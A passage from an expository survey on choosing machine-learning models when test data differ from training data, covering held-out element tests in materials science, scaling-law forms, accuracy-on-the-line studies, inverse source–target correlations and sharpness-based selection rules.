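Leaving a chemical element out of the training data is often an easier test than it sounds. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests on three databases, each leaving out an element, a group of elements or a type of crystal symmetry. The models predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 for 85 percent of the left-out elements, and boosted decision trees did so for 68 percent.

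To find out why, they mapped the materials using the models' internal representations or input features and measured how densely the training data covered each test material. When magnesium was left out of training, 76 percent of the test materials lay in well-covered regions. When oxygen was left out, 87 percent lay outside well-covered regions, and R² on those materials was close to 0. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92 percent lay in well-covered regions, although an earlier study had presented good predictions for them as an emergent ability of large models.

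The best model differed between easy and hard tests. ALIGNN had the lowest error on random splits (0.033 electronvolts per atom, against 0.090 for a random forest) and was clearly the best on easy elements such as iron. On hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest cases, the random forest came first or second. Holding out iron to choose a model for hydrogen compounds would therefore probably have led to a poor choice.

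The same problem arises in choosing when to stop training. When fluorine compounds were left out of training, the error of boosted trees on those compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose, while their error on familiar materials kept falling. Choosing by source validation would have meant using a version from well after the error on fluorine compounds began to rise. Adding data could also increase error. On the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials raised ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds about fivefold.

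Measuring coverage before choosing a hold-out would help avoid tests that are too easy, though Li and colleagues note that coverage predicts error only imperfectly. Some researchers instead define the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation by the result. The review *Can machines learn density functionals* (2025) counts a prediction as interpolation if it turns out to be accurate, but this can be judged only afterwards, so the definition cannot guide the choice of a test. For molecules, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) finds that good performance on familiar data does not guarantee the same under every kind of shift, and recommends matching the selection test to the intended use.

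### Choosing the form of a scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to forecast larger ones, so they need a form that extrapolates. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, compared four forms, where ε is the error and x the amount of data:

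- ε = βxᶜ, a pure power law (c is negative);
- ε = ε∞ + βxᶜ, which levels off at ε∞;
- ε = β(1/x + γ)⁻ᶜ, which also levels off;
- (ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = βxᶜ, their own proposal, which also flattens at small x, near the error ε₀ of random guessing.

In most tests, they fitted each form to the lower half of the range of x and scored it on the upper half. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a 1 percent error counted the same for large and small values.

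How well a curve fits may indicate little about how well it extrapolates. For an image model trained on up to 500 million examples, curves of the second form with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly coincided. An exponent of −0.24 gave the best fit, but −0.40 gave the best predictions between one and two billion examples. Increasing the data tenfold reduces the part of the error above ε∞ by 42 percent with an exponent of −0.24 and by 60 percent with −0.40.

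The new form gave the best forecasts on more than 70 percent of 72 image tasks. Its lead was smaller for language models, and on ten other language tests it tied with the third form.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, then added a form that allows the exponent to change. With one such break, it is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or another measure of performance. The exponent is about −c₀ well below x = d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. This form gave the best forecasts on 69 percent of the same image tasks and 75 percent of 20 language tasks. The form that had previously won on the image tasks was now best on 14 percent of them. These comparisons cover only the forms that were tested, so a better one may still exist.

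The late bend in the line example also occurs in real models learning to add four-digit numbers. Their error starts to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could forecast the rest of the curve only if their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed runs with at least 415. If all the runs had been below the bend, holding out the largest of them would not have revealed it.

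A later method, from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), also selects on the edge of the data and then refits, but it forecasts performance as several quantities, such as model size, data and training steps, vary together. It splits the observed runs so that no training run exceeds any validation run in all of these quantities at once. It uses the validation runs to choose the number of breaks and the strength of a penalty on the exponents, then returns those runs to the training set and refits. A separate set of held-out runs tests the final forecast.

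Their form was the best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three of its rivals were simplified versions that can, with enough terms, approximate the same curves. The advantage therefore seems to come from the formula's structure, such as its separate limits for model size and data. These results compare formulas, so they do not show whether validating on the edge chose the number of breaks better than a random split would have.

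### The cost of withholding the edge

The outermost points are usually the most informative for extrapolation. Suppose we fit a straight line to 11 points at x = 0, 1, …, 10 and predict at x = 15. The standard error of the fitted line there equals the standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement. If we hold out the points at x = 8, 9 and 10, it is 1.8 times as large. Refitting the chosen model to all 11 points recovers the lost precision, but the choice was still based on the less precise fits. This can put a flexible model at a disadvantage if the inner points barely determine its constants, even if the full data would determine them well.

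There are also few ways to split the data, because a range of sizes has only one upper end, whereas a random split can be redrawn hundreds of times. Moving the cut-off gives several tests, but they share most of their points, and lower cut-offs leave little data for fitting. For machine translation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had so few points per curve that they fitted runs with up to 256 million sentence pairs and scored each functional form on a single run with 512 million, so one unusual run could have changed which form they chose.

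How far the test extends beyond the fitted range also matters. Two pure power laws with exponents of −0.24 and −0.40 that agree at one size differ by only 12 percent after a doubling, but by a factor of two after a hundredfold increase. A test that reaches twice the fitted range may therefore barely separate forms that disagree badly at the scale of interest. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* includes a forecast that stayed accurate at more than 100,000 times the largest fitted scale, but success over a short distance is evidence for a longer one only if no further break in the scaling curve lies in between.

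### Real data and constructed tests

Studies of real materials and training runs include complications that a benchmark designer might not think of. For example, hydrogen compounds proved harder to predict than magnesium compounds, and a large training set made those predictions worse. The pool may contain no correct formula, and the data have the gaps and clusters that users will face. Unlike tests on invented equations, these studies can therefore show whether a procedure is useful in a particular field.

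A test built from a known function provides the right answer at any distance beyond the data. A real dataset ends at its last measurement, so reserving points beyond those used for selection, to test the chosen model, leaves a narrower range for fitting. With a known function, one can also repeat the experiment with fresh noise and vary one feature at a time. In the line example, suppose we keep the three inner measurements, make the outer ones exact, and move the point where the function levels off. The rule switches to the curve only if the function levels off below about x = 5.1. If it levels off at 5.5, which is still within the range of the data, the rule picks the line.

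## Does accuracy on familiar data preserve the ranking of models?

Source validation works only if models that do better on held-out data from the training regime also tend to do better in the target regime. Researchers can check this by training many models on the same data and plotting each one's *target accuracy* (its accuracy in the target regime) on the vertical axis against its *source accuracy* (its accuracy on the held-out training-regime data) on the horizontal axis. If the points form a narrow rising band, source accuracy ranks the models well. If the band is vertical, models with nearly the same source accuracy differ in target accuracy, so source accuracy can't be used to choose among them. If the band falls, choosing the models with the highest source accuracy tends to select those that do worse in the target regime.

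### Accuracy on the line

Early studies of this kind mostly used new test sets that closely copied old ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the design to many other shifts. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks. When each model's accuracy on the familiar data was plotted against its accuracy on the shifted data, the points lay close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets.

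| Training data | Target data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten classes) | New photos collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, different source of photos | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photos collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-generated objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
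| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines are this straight only after a *probit* transformation of both accuracies. It replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), the point below which a standard normal distribution has probability *a*. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1. If the target probit is always 0.6 lower than the source probit, models with source accuracies of 90, 95 and 99 percent have target accuracies of about 75, 85 and 96 percent. Their error rates are two and a half to four times as high as on the source data, but their ranking is the same.

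On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line. The distance bounds from an earlier section do not predict this, because they make target accuracy predictable only when it is close to source accuracy, and on these lines it can be much lower.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Inputs from two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. In the target regime, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1, the probit of source accuracy is w·μ/σ. The probit of target accuracy is

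(α/γ)(w·μ/σ) + (β/γσ)(w·Δ)

The first term gives a line with slope α/γ, and the second gives the scatter around it. With many input variables, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed w. For 100,000 variables, w·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the scatter almost vanishes.

This argument requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. If the shift changes a feature they rely on, such as the surgical ink in the first section, w·Δ can be large and differ between models. The argument also depends on the shape of the spread. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photos, R² was 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photos.

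### From a correlation to a choice

A high correlation across thousands of models does not guarantee a good choice between two similar ones. Suppose target accuracy follows a line with slope 1, measured in percentage points, and individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. Model A leads model B by 0.5 points on familiar data. Its expected lead in the target regime is also 0.5 points, but both models deviate from the line. If their deviations are independent and normally distributed, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2√2, or 2.83 points. The probability that A is better in the target regime is therefore

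Φ(0.5/2.83) = 57 percent

A would need a lead of about 4.7 points for the probability to reach 95 percent. Even without a larger lead, the probability is higher if the two models tend to deviate in the same direction, as two versions of one network might. If their deviations have a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 71 percent.

R² does not show this, because it also depends on how widely the models differ in source accuracy. The next table keeps the same line and 2-point scatter but changes the spread of source accuracies in the pool. The last column is the average regret from choosing, of 20 models, the one with the highest source accuracy, assuming normal distributions.

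| Standard deviation of source accuracy | R² | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 | 0.4 points |
| 3 points | 0.69 | 1.1 points |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 2.3 points |

Published plots often resemble the first row because they include models ranging from simple classifiers to the best networks. Someone choosing among 20 well-tuned networks may face a case like the last row. The published R² would then greatly overstate how reliable source validation is for that choice.

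### Equal source accuracy, different target accuracy

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals. Among models with a source accuracy of 95 percent, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training with strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably.

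D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification. They showed that changing only the random seed is enough to produce a wide range of results on Camelyon17. McCoy and colleagues had reported a similar result for language in 2019, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and scored similarly on the standard test, MNLI.

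The copies' scores varied widely on HANS, a set of sentences constructed so that shortcuts such as matching words give the wrong answer. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. A copy that relies on shared words and one that has learned the grammar can do equally well on ordinary sentences. A larger validation set of ordinary sentences would measure their scores more precisely, but it might still not show which copy has learned the grammar.

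### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks of the same design that differed in their random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each. For each network, they used ten new seeds and stopped after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers in total. For nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

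The differences in source accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the classifiers in each group to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of source accuracy and made the falling trend obvious. The same plots also showed a rising trend, which suggests that target accuracy improves with source accuracy up to a point and then declines.

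Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which has photos of birds against misleading backgrounds. The version of a model with the highest source accuracy often did not have the highest target accuracy, so source validation was a poor guide to when to stop training. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

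In a linear example in the paper, adding a misleading feature lowers the error in the training regime and raises it in the target regime. If models classified some share of the Colored MNIST pictures by colour and the rest by shape, moving from all shape to all colour would raise accuracy in the training regime from 75 to 85 percent. The effect on accuracy in the target regime would depend on how often colour matches the label there.

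| Colour matches the label in the target | Target accuracy, shape only | Target accuracy, colour only | Change in target accuracy per point of source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | −1.5 |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | −6.5 |

The correlation turns negative as soon as colour becomes less reliable than shape, even if colour still predicts the label better than chance, as it does at 60 percent.

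Noisy training data can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noise combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the target error and describe when it is large.

### How the pool can create or hide a correlation

The choice of models to plot can change the apparent result. When Teney and colleagues plotted only their ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern for this dataset. The networks differed so much in overall target accuracy that the smaller trend within each one was no longer visible.

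Selecting models by source accuracy before plotting them has the same effect. Lynch and colleagues tuned every method for source accuracy on Spawrious, a benchmark of images with misleading backgrounds, and reported no correlation between source and target accuracy. All their methods had source accuracies of 98 to 99 percent, a range that Teney and colleagues object is too narrow to reveal a trade-off. A model that gave up five points of source accuracy for a large gain in the target regime would not have appeared on the plot.

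A mixed pool can also produce a strong correlation that is useless for choosing the best model. Here are six made-up models:

| | Weak 1 | Weak 2 | Weak 3 | Strong 1 | Strong 2 | Strong 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 60 | 61 | 62 | 90 | 91 | 92 |
| Target accuracy | 42 | 41 | 40 | 72 | 71 | 70 |

The ordinary correlation across all six models is 0.99 because the strong models beat the weak ones everywhere. Among the three strong models it is −1, and choosing by source validation gives the worst of them. Rank transfer, the measure that Nagarsekar and colleagues apply to biological tasks, is 0.54 across all six, which is some indication of this problem.

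Pretraining can divide a pool into groups that follow different lines. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch on the wildlife photos, but both kinds followed the same line on the satellite images and the new CIFAR-10 photos. The researchers suggest that pretraining on ImageNet, which has many camera angles, may make networks more robust to new viewpoints. This would help with new wildlife cameras but less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. If one group's line is higher, a model from that group can be more accurate in the target regime despite a lower source accuracy. Source validation may then rank models correctly within each group but not across groups.

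### Do the benchmarks contain the harmful shifts?

Source and target accuracy have a strong positive correlation on many benchmarks. This might be because misleading shortcuts rarely matter in practice, or because the benchmarks do not change the shortcuts enough to harm the models that use them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second explanation holds for many of these benchmarks. If a benchmark changed the shortcuts enough, the correlation should not be strong and positive. By this standard, most leading benchmarks are poor tests of methods designed to avoid shortcuts.

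An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for a reliable test. In the target regime, the shortcut must either reverse direction or become sufficiently weaker relative to the noise. The last two rows of the colour table give an example of each case.

The argument concerns which benchmarks can test a method, and it does not establish how often harmful shifts occur in practice. If a benchmark shows a strong linear relationship between source and target accuracy, source validation will rank widely different models well for a target that resembles the benchmark. The relationship is not evidence about a target where a shortcut stops working. Agreement on the line, a related pattern in how often pairs of models give the same answer, can provide some evidence from unlabelled inputs.

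### Trends hidden by averaging

Even when the line holds for a whole target dataset, it may not hold for large parts of that dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search method called OODSelect to find such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each one classified correctly. The method then looks for the subset of a given size on which target accuracy has the most negative correlation with source accuracy, by giving every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusting the weights step by step. They checked the result by measuring the correlation on models not used in the search.

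The table shows the largest subsets they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photos | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
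| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole target set and −0.60 over the subset. The signs can differ because gains on the remaining X-rays can outweigh losses on the subset. For example, if each extra point of source accuracy lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on 77 percent of the X-rays and raises it by 2 points on the other 23 percent, overall accuracy rises by 0.3 points. Source validation would then choose the best model on average, but that model would be worse for about three quarters of the X-rays.

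A search designed to find negative correlations will find some by chance, so the result needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which means the search did not just collect hard or mislabelled cases. On the X-rays, the negative correlation also persisted, though with a different strength, when the models used to check the subset had a different architecture from those used to find it. In that subset, 68 percent of patients had certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, compared with 61 percent overall.

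The method needs target labels, so someone who has none cannot use it as a warning. It also does not show that source validation fails on the full target sets. Salaudeen and colleagues made their main claim more cautious between versions. The preprint says the positive correlation is "often" a product of combining different kinds of examples, and the published version says it "can be".

### Recent cases

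Whether validation scores identify the best model can also depend on how complicated the shortcut is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests methods for removing shortcuts from trained networks, including a setting for where in the network to apply the correction. On a simple dataset of squares, the location with the best validation score, an average over groups of examples, was also best on the test data. On a version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, location 1 had the best validation score, but location 6 was best on the test data. The study also warns that the groups that break the shortcut may contain very few validation examples. With only two, an extensive search can turn up a model that gets both right by luck.

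Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions, and tested them on images from other institutions. They measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true areas match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. They ran six searches over learning rates or other training settings, each time choosing a setting by validation on familiar data. In five of the six searches, another setting did better on at least one test set.

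That count makes source validation look worse than it was. A rule with an 80 percent chance of finding the best setting on each of three independent test sets would find it on all three only 51 percent of the time. The performance losses were also small, for example in the search for a learning rate on polyp images, which trained only a small part of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

| Learning rate | Validation | ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three outside sets |
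|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8866 | 0.7256 | 0.6509 | 0.8558 | 0.7441 |
| 0.003 | 0.8712 | 0.7293 | 0.5689 | 0.8273 | 0.7085 |
| 0.001 | 0.8958 | 0.7204 | 0.6867 | 0.8634 | 0.7568 |
| 0.0003 | 0.8826 | 0.6892 | 0.6604 | 0.8587 | 0.7361 |

The learning rate with the best validation score was 0.001. On ColonDB, the rank correlation between validation and target scores is −0.4, but the regret is only 0.009, which is less than the 0.013 by which repeating a training run with identical settings could change a score. Validation scores put all four learning rates in the right order for the average of the three outside sets. The order stays the same without CVC-T, whose images all appear in ColonDB as well. Kutlusan and Li show from their searches that the best setting can differ between test sets, but they do not claim that choosing by validation measurably lowers target scores.

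Choosing between types of network was riskier. On the breast images, a network trained from scratch scored 0.824 in validation and the adapted DINOv2 scored 0.803. On the two outside sets, the network trained from scratch scored 0.646 and 0.598, while DINOv2 scored 0.713 and 0.705, so choosing by source validation would have meant using the worse model on both. The lead in validation is uncertain, because the validation set had only 54 images and was also used to decide when to stop training. But DINOv2 was ahead on all eight outside sets in the study, including those for polyps, where the two types were about equal on familiar data. As with the wildlife photos, pretraining seems to have changed the relationship between source and target accuracy.

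Source accuracy is even less useful for choosing pretraining data, because models trained on different datasets may not share a training regime in which to compare them. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses a few unlabelled target examples to compare how a network's internal activations on source and target inputs change as training continues or another setting increases. The method continues while the two sets of activations move in a similar way and stops when they start to move in opposite directions.

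Guiroy and colleagues report that their method better chooses when to stop pretraining on ImageNet for later use on photos of food, plants and wildlife, with as few as five target examples. They also report that the same principle works for selecting pretraining data. They assume that target error usually falls to a single minimum and then rises. When the shift is small, they expect the method to make the same choice as source validation, and that choice should then be close to the best one.

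## Tests of sharpness and other properties of the trained network

Source validation can't separate candidates that score almost the same on source data, and it is misleading when their ranking changes in the target regime. Researchers have therefore looked for useful differences inside the trained networks. The measures in this section require only the network and some data from the training regime, so one can compute them before seeing any target input.

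### What one can measure

The simplest measure is the number of parameters. A larger model, like a longer formula, may fit more patterns by chance. Another measure is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. When the weights are small, the network's output changes only gradually with its input, which should make large errors on new inputs less likely.

*Sharpness* is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. If the loss in the target regime is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss, a network in a wide, flat valley will still have a low loss there, while one in a narrow valley may not. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights form a matrix H, the *Hessian*. At a minimum, adding independent random noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss on average by about

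(ρ²/2) tr(H)

where tr(H), the *trace*, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The most harmful change of total length ρ raises the loss by about

(ρ²/2) λ_max

where λ_max is the *top eigenvalue*, the curvature in the steepest direction. The two measures can disagree. If one network has curvatures of 10 and 0 in its two main directions and another has 6 and 6, the first has the higher top eigenvalue but the second has the higher trace.

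Both measures can also differ between sets of weights that give identical predictions. For example, a network with one ReLU unit might predict v × max(0, ux). On a single training example with x = 1 and correct answer 1, its squared error is (uv − 1)² when u is positive. The weights u = v = 1 give the same prediction for every input as u = 10 and v = 0.1, but the trace is 4 for the first pair and 200 for the second. *Adaptive sharpness* corrects this by making the noise on each weight proportional to the weight's size, which gives 4 for both pairs.

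Other measures use the network's *representations*, the lists of numbers that its hidden layers compute for each input. If the representations of one class form a compact, well-connected group, a somewhat unusual example of that class may be more likely to fall within the group.

### Sharpness in image and language models

Early studies on small image datasets found that flatter networks often had lower error on new data from the training regime. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether lower adaptive sharpness also goes with lower error in larger models, including in new regimes. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, because the geometric argument applies to points on the same loss surface.

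Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 56 image networks from scratch on ImageNet and found that the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, on familiar pictures and on shifted versions. They also tested versions of CLIP and BERT fine-tuned on particular tasks. In several cases the sharper networks consistently did better in the target regime. Sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped accuracy in some experiments and hurt it in others. They also mention a 2021 study by Vedantam and others, in which a measure of sharpness did not correlate well with performance outside the training regime on small datasets.

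### Choosing networks for molecules, proteins and drugs

A selection rule can be useful even when the correlation is weak, since the flattest network could still be a good choice. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested selection directly on biological data. In each of 20 or 30 repetitions per task, they trained a new pool of 48 networks that differed in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth, and applied every rule to that same pool.

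The molecular tasks were to predict how readily a compound dissolves in fat and how easily it passes through a layer of intestinal cells. Some target sets contained only compounds with unfamiliar molecular frameworks. In two protein tasks, the networks predicted how well variants of a protein work. The last task was to predict how cancer cells respond to drugs absent from the training data.

Besides the top eigenvalue, they tested a score of their own that takes less compute, the average squared output of the hidden units. If the last layer predicts w × a, where a is the output of a hidden unit, the squared error (wa − y)² has second derivative 2a² with respect to w, so large outputs mean high curvature in that layer's weights. The score averages over all hidden layers and takes the highest value found in any batch of 64 training examples. This goes beyond the mathematical argument, which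 covers only the last layer and gives bounds that need not rank different networks correctly.

Rank transfer, the correlation between the candidates' rankings on validation data and in the target regime, was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks. It was 0.19 for unseen drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 for the two protein tasks, Amylase and Hydrophobic Core. The next table gives the chosen network's median squared error on four tasks, scaled by the variance of the training targets. These results exclude networks in which most hidden units had stopped responding.

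| | Fat solubility, new frameworks | Unseen drugs | Amylase | Hydrophobic Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank transfer | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Source validation | 0.495 | 0.709 | 2.58 | 22.9 |
| Lowest activation score | 0.506 | 0.726 | 2.12 | 22.8 |
| Lowest top eigenvalue | 0.521 | 0.705 | 2.38 | 25.3 |
| Fewest parameters | 0.539 | 0.687 | 2.25 | 22.1 |
| Random choice | 0.535 | 0.730 | 2.51 | 23.0 |
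| Best in the pool | 0.477 | 0.667 | 1.47 | 20.6 |

Comparisons within each pool are more reliable than comparisons of these medians. For example, choosing the fewest parameters appears to work best by median for unseen drugs, but it did worse than validation in 11 of the 20 pools. On fat solubility, the activation score has a higher median error than validation, but it did better in 13 pools and worse in only 4, mostly by small margins.

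The network measures did not become more useful as validation became less reliable, contrary to what Nagarsekar and colleagues had expected. They also tried adding each candidate's rank on validation loss to its rank on the activation score. This rule did significantly better than validation alone on fat solubility but significantly worse on Hydrophobic Core, where validation was least reliable.

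Validation can work even when the target data are hard. For the fat solubility task in the table, the researchers chose validation compounds with familiar frameworks and target compounds with new ones, expecting validation to fail, but rank transfer was still 0.72. In another test, they moved the drug examples that all the networks found hard into the target set. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another, because the hard examples raised every network's error by a similar amount.

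### When sharper networks did better

On Hydrophobic Core, the networks learned to predict fitness from protein variants of below-median fitness and were tested on variants fitter than any in the training data. Choosing the network with the lowest top eigenvalue was worse than choosing at random, and worse than choosing by validation in 27 of 30 pools. Among networks with the same architecture, the rank correlation between top eigenvalue and target error was −0.76, so sharper networks tended to have lower error. On the fat solubility task, the same correlation was −0.05.

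Choosing the sharpest network might have worked well on Hydrophobic Core, but discovering that the usual preference for flatter networks should be reversed required target labels. Compared with the networks that validation chose, the best networks in these pools typically had twice the learning rate, four times the width, and less dropout. Validation data from the lower half of the fitness range gave no sign that these settings would be better.

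Choosing the network with the fewest parameters beat validation in 18 pools on this task and lost in 2. The best networks were wider, so this does not show that small networks extrapolate better. Each pool had between one and five networks of the smallest size, and the rule took the first, so its learning rate and dropout were effectively random. These happened to be closer to the best settings than the ones validation tended to select.

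### A win for networks that had stopped working

On Amylase, selecting networks by activation score beat selecting them by validation in all 20 pools, with a median improvement of 1.39 in squared error. But in the typical network selected this way, 99.8 percent of the hidden units gave zero for every training example checked, so the network gives almost the same prediction for every protein.

Dead networks have activation scores close to zero, so choosing the lowest score favours them. Choosing the lowest top eigenvalue has the same problem. The top eigenvalue in these networks is at least 2, because the squared error has second derivative 2 with respect to a constant b added to every prediction. Collapsed networks have top eigenvalues near this minimum, and the rule chose one in every Amylase pool.

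The models selected using the score had a median error of 1.145, compared with 2.54 for those selected by validation. But always predicting the average of the training data also gives an error of 1.145. By squared error alone, that constant prediction would be the better choice, though it doesn't require a neural network. It also can't rank variants, which a biologist needs in order to decide which ones to test.

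Nagarsekar and colleagues then removed every network that had constant predictions or more than half of its hidden units dead. This left a median of 11 of the 48 networks per pool. The activation score's advantage fell to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. Removing only the networks with constant predictions was not enough, because the score then selected networks with about 96 percent dead units.

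Collapse also distorted measured rank transfer. Including the dead networks changed it from 0.01 to −0.75 on Amylase, because these networks did badly on validation data but well on the target data. The researchers devised the rule for excluding them only after seeing the suspicious result, so they report the analyses both with and without the exclusion.

### A smaller gap can mean a worse model

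Many studies test whether a measure predicts the generalisation gap. But a model's target loss is its training loss plus the gap, so a model with a smaller gap can still be the worse choice. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.05 has a higher target loss than one with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20. Choosing the network with the smaller gap would be wrong here, even if the measure predicted both gaps perfectly.

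This helps explain why the activation score was a poor guide. On the molecular tasks it correlated positively with the gap, between 0.16 and 0.35 after accounting for architecture and learning rate, but selecting networks by this score was not consistently better than selecting them by validation. The same conflict occurs between training methods. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that methods designed for new domains have smaller gaps than ordinary training on most problems, but ordinary training is usually more accurate in the new domains. The paper suggests that the specialized methods give up too much accuracy on the training data.

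Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, also judge selection by the gap, but measure it in accuracy. They trained three types of image network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on artificially damaged or perturbed versions of the test pictures. They warn that minimising the gap does not generally maximise accuracy on the damaged pictures.

Their main analysis reduces this problem by keeping only networks with an average cross-entropy loss of at most 0.01 on the source data. A misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, so these networks can misclassify at most about 1.4 percent of those pictures. If nearly every network is almost perfect on the training data, the one with the smallest gap is also close to the most accurate on damaged pictures. However, Nakai and colleagues did not plan the cutoff in advance, and they call the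 resulting rankings exploratory.

Several measures of sharpness were among their best individual signals, as were measures of how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. The input measures seem well suited to damaged pictures, where the input changes but the object stays the same. Predicting proteins that work better than any in the training data is a different problem, so this positive result does not contradict the result on Hydrophobic Core.

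Nakai and colleagues also compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, such as learning rate or weight decay, and counted how often each measure put them in the wrong order. A measure could look good on average but fail for particular settings. Some measures that predicted the gap poorly on ordinary test pictures predicted it better on the altered ones. The researchers therefore recommend testing a measure on the kind of shift it will be used for.

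### Scores from the shape of the representations

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, rank saved versions of a network using the shape of its representations. They take 100 labelled source examples per class and link two examples of the same class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. From the resulting graphs they compute three main quantities:

- The *log-determinant* summarises how complex and redundant the connections within a class are as a whole.
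- *Ollivier–Ricci curvature* measures how regular the connections are around each example, by comparing the neighbourhoods of linked points.
- Topological measures count features such as loops and separate fragments.

The final score is a weighted sum of these quantities and of terms for disagreement between the first two. The weights are learned from altered copies of the source representations, without target data. Rotating the representations or adding mild noise should barely change the score, while shuffling the labels or features should make it worse.

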